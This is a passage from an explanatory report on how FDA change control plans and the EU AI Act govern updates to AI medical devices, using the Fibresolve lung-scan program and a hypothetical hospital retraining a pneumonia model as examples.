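A plan can't change what the device is for. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* also notes that a plan isn't blanket permission for a system to learn by itself. FDA will consider plans with automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far those updates can go. A manufacturer doesn't have to make a planned change, but if it otherwise departs from its plan, the law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and FDA can seek to seize it or obtain a court order.

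*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, and only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that, in the same study, 72% of the 43 plans reported a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. The study used FDA databases, so some of the missing parts may exist in confidential applications.

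Among the plans that described how users would learn of a change, 70% relied on new labeling or instructions, 33% on a notice in the program itself, and 18% on release notes, with some using more than one method. A radiologist who has used a program for a year is unlikely to reread its instructions, so many users could miss a change that affects when they should trust it. In its 2024 text, FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether users will be able to decline an update and whether there is a plan for rolling it back, but it does not require either.

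### A lung program that changed under its plan

Fibresolve analyzes CT scans to help doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, from similar diseases. In 2024, the FDA authorized the first version with a change control plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compare the first and second versions in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Several of them work for Imvaria, which makes Fibresolve.

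The second version adds a network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air the patient can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the program falls back on the first version. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 83 patients with the disease | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
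| Specificity, 217 patients without it | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan required evidence that neither measure had fallen by more than 10 points, so the new version passed. Both gains could be due to chance.

The two versions gave the same answer for 290 of the 300 patients. The percentages imply that version 2 was right on 8 of the other 10 and version 1 on 2. Version 2 therefore kept 220 of version 1's 222 correct answers, a compatibility of 99.1%. A doctor who knew version 1 well would have very little to relearn.

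The test has some weaknesses as a model for future updates. The 10-point margin is generous, since it allows a true fall in sensitivity from 41% to 32%, which would mean finding over a fifth fewer cases. The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018. Reusing them makes the comparison quick and precise, but it can't show whether either version works on current patients, which is a main reason for allowing updates. If Imvaria tests many more versions on the same 300 patients, it may eventually choose one that suits those patients by luck. However, comparing every new version with the original would reveal a gradual decline.

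### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers AI in many fields and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment under EU device law. The Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and an organization that uses it, such as a hospital, a "deployer". Before release, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements.

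Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware that they may tend to rely on the system too much. An update can make overseers' understanding of the system's limits out of date.

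Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. This wording fits a false alarm that comes true better than it fits the ward alarm, whose successes distorted the records. It is also unclear whether the requirement covers a model that learns only when developers retrain it every year on records it has influenced.

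Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment.

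This exception resembles FDA's plan but is much less developed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of future changes must be, and that EU device law has no direct equivalent to the concept of substantial modification. So a manufacturer can't be sure that a plan written for FDA would satisfy a European assessor.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. These dates still stood in late November 2026, and Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension.

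A system on the market before its compliance date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterward, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply anyway. This gives manufacturers a reason to leave older models unchanged. For example, a company that leaves its pneumonia program alone in September 2028 could avoid duties that a redesign would trigger.

### A hospital that retrains on its own patients

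Suppose the hospital with older patients wants to raise its pneumonia program from 78% by retraining it on 5,000 of its own X-rays. Who may do this, and who is then responsible for the result? The answer depends mainly on who does the retraining:

| | United States | EU, once the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains, as its plan allows | No new application, and the manufacturer stays responsible | No new assessment, and the manufacturer stays responsible |
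| The manufacturer retrains outside its plan | A new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | A new assessment if the change is substantial |
| The hospital retrains by itself | The manufacturer's plan doesn't cover it, and the hospital may take on a manufacturer's duties | If the change is substantial, the hospital becomes the provider and needs a new assessment |

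The ventilator example shows that FDA accepts retraining for particular sites. The hospital could supply the X-rays while the manufacturer trained, tested and installed the new version. If the hospital did the work itself, it could count as a remanufacturer, which FDA's general rules define as anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance or safety specifications. It is less clear how strictly FDA would apply this rule to a hospital that used the new version only on its own patients.

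Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The original provider is no longer responsible for that version, but generally has to share the technical information the new provider needs. Article 43 requires a new assessment even if the current deployer is the only user. If a hospital retrained a system on new X-rays, that would probably count as a substantial modification if the original provider hadn't planned for it, because the Act's requirements cover both training data and accuracy.

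As the provider, the hospital would have to document the model, run a quality management system and monitor the program in use. Few hospitals have the staff for this, so most would do better to ask the manufacturer to make the change. The manufacturer may refuse, since it would have to test and maintain a separate version for every hospital that asked.

Whoever retrains the system needs to show that the retraining worked. Suppose the new version finds 86 of the next 100 pneumonia cases and the old one finds 78, with 12 found only by the new version and 4 only by the old one. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. With 200 cases and the same proportions, that probability falls below 1%. If the hospital confirms four cases a week, the larger test takes almost a year. The hospital would also need to look for pneumonia in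 patients whom neither version flagged, or it would overestimate the share of cases each version finds.

### Do fixed versions protect patients?

The case for fixed versions is strongest when retraining is likely to make the model worse, as in the simulations by Vaid and colleagues, or to cause errors where doctors have learned to expect none. Staff can also learn the faults of a version that doesn't change.

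Keeping a model fixed after approval can cause problems because patients change even if the model doesn't, as when COVID-19 disrupted sepsis alerts. Regulatory delays can also keep improvements from patients. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns of bottlenecks if manufacturers don't have well-designed change control plans. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that an improvement could take years to reach clinical use under the old rules. Their own device only weakly supports this argument, because its second version wasn't detectably better than the first.

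Much of this dispute depends on how quickly someone would notice a bad update. Suppose an update to the pneumonia program has a 60% chance of raising sensitivity from 78% to 86% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 60%. At a hospital with 200 cases a year, a good update finds 16 more cases. A bad one misses 36 more if it runs all year, but only 3 more if the hospital rolls it back after a month. On average, the updated program would find about 5 fewer cases a year without a rollback and about 8 more with one.

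The hospital sees only about 17 cases a month, too few to tell 60% from 78% reliably. Fifty similar hospitals using the same version would together see over 800. This is a good reason to prefer a shared update to separate ones, even though local retraining would fit each hospital's patients better. A hospital that wants its own version can start with a silent run.

Approving changes in advance therefore seems better than freezing the model, as long as the tests use data from recent patients and someone monitors the results after release. The FDA has moved in this direction. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, its 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses plans for detecting changes in the data after release. Without monitoring, or where treatment has distorted the records used for retraining, keeping the old version is often safer.

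### Testing the machine without the doctor

Both regimes mostly test the machine alone. In FDA's intensive-care example, the manufacturer compares the false alarms and sensitivity of two models without testing how nurses respond to them. FDA and the Canadian and British regulators share a principle that developers should focus on "the performance of the human-AI team". But *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of cleared devices, notes that FDA doesn't present its principles as strict requirements. The update to Fibresolve passed without a test of doctors using it, although FDA authorized the program to help them diagnose patients.

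Article 14 of the AI Act requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. It doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch, or require a provider to measure that share again after an update. A program could formally comply even if doctors corrected only a third of its errors, as the physicians who used CORA did.

A full trial with doctors for every update would remove much of the speed that a change control plan is meant to provide. A smaller test could concentrate on cases where the old and new versions disagree. For Fibresolve, these were 10 of 300 patients. Doctors who knew the old version could diagnose these cases using the new one. The test would also include enough unchanged cases that the doctors couldn't tell which were which. The manufacturer would need to pool disagreements from several thousand patients to get a reliable result, but each doctor would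 have to read only a small share of them.
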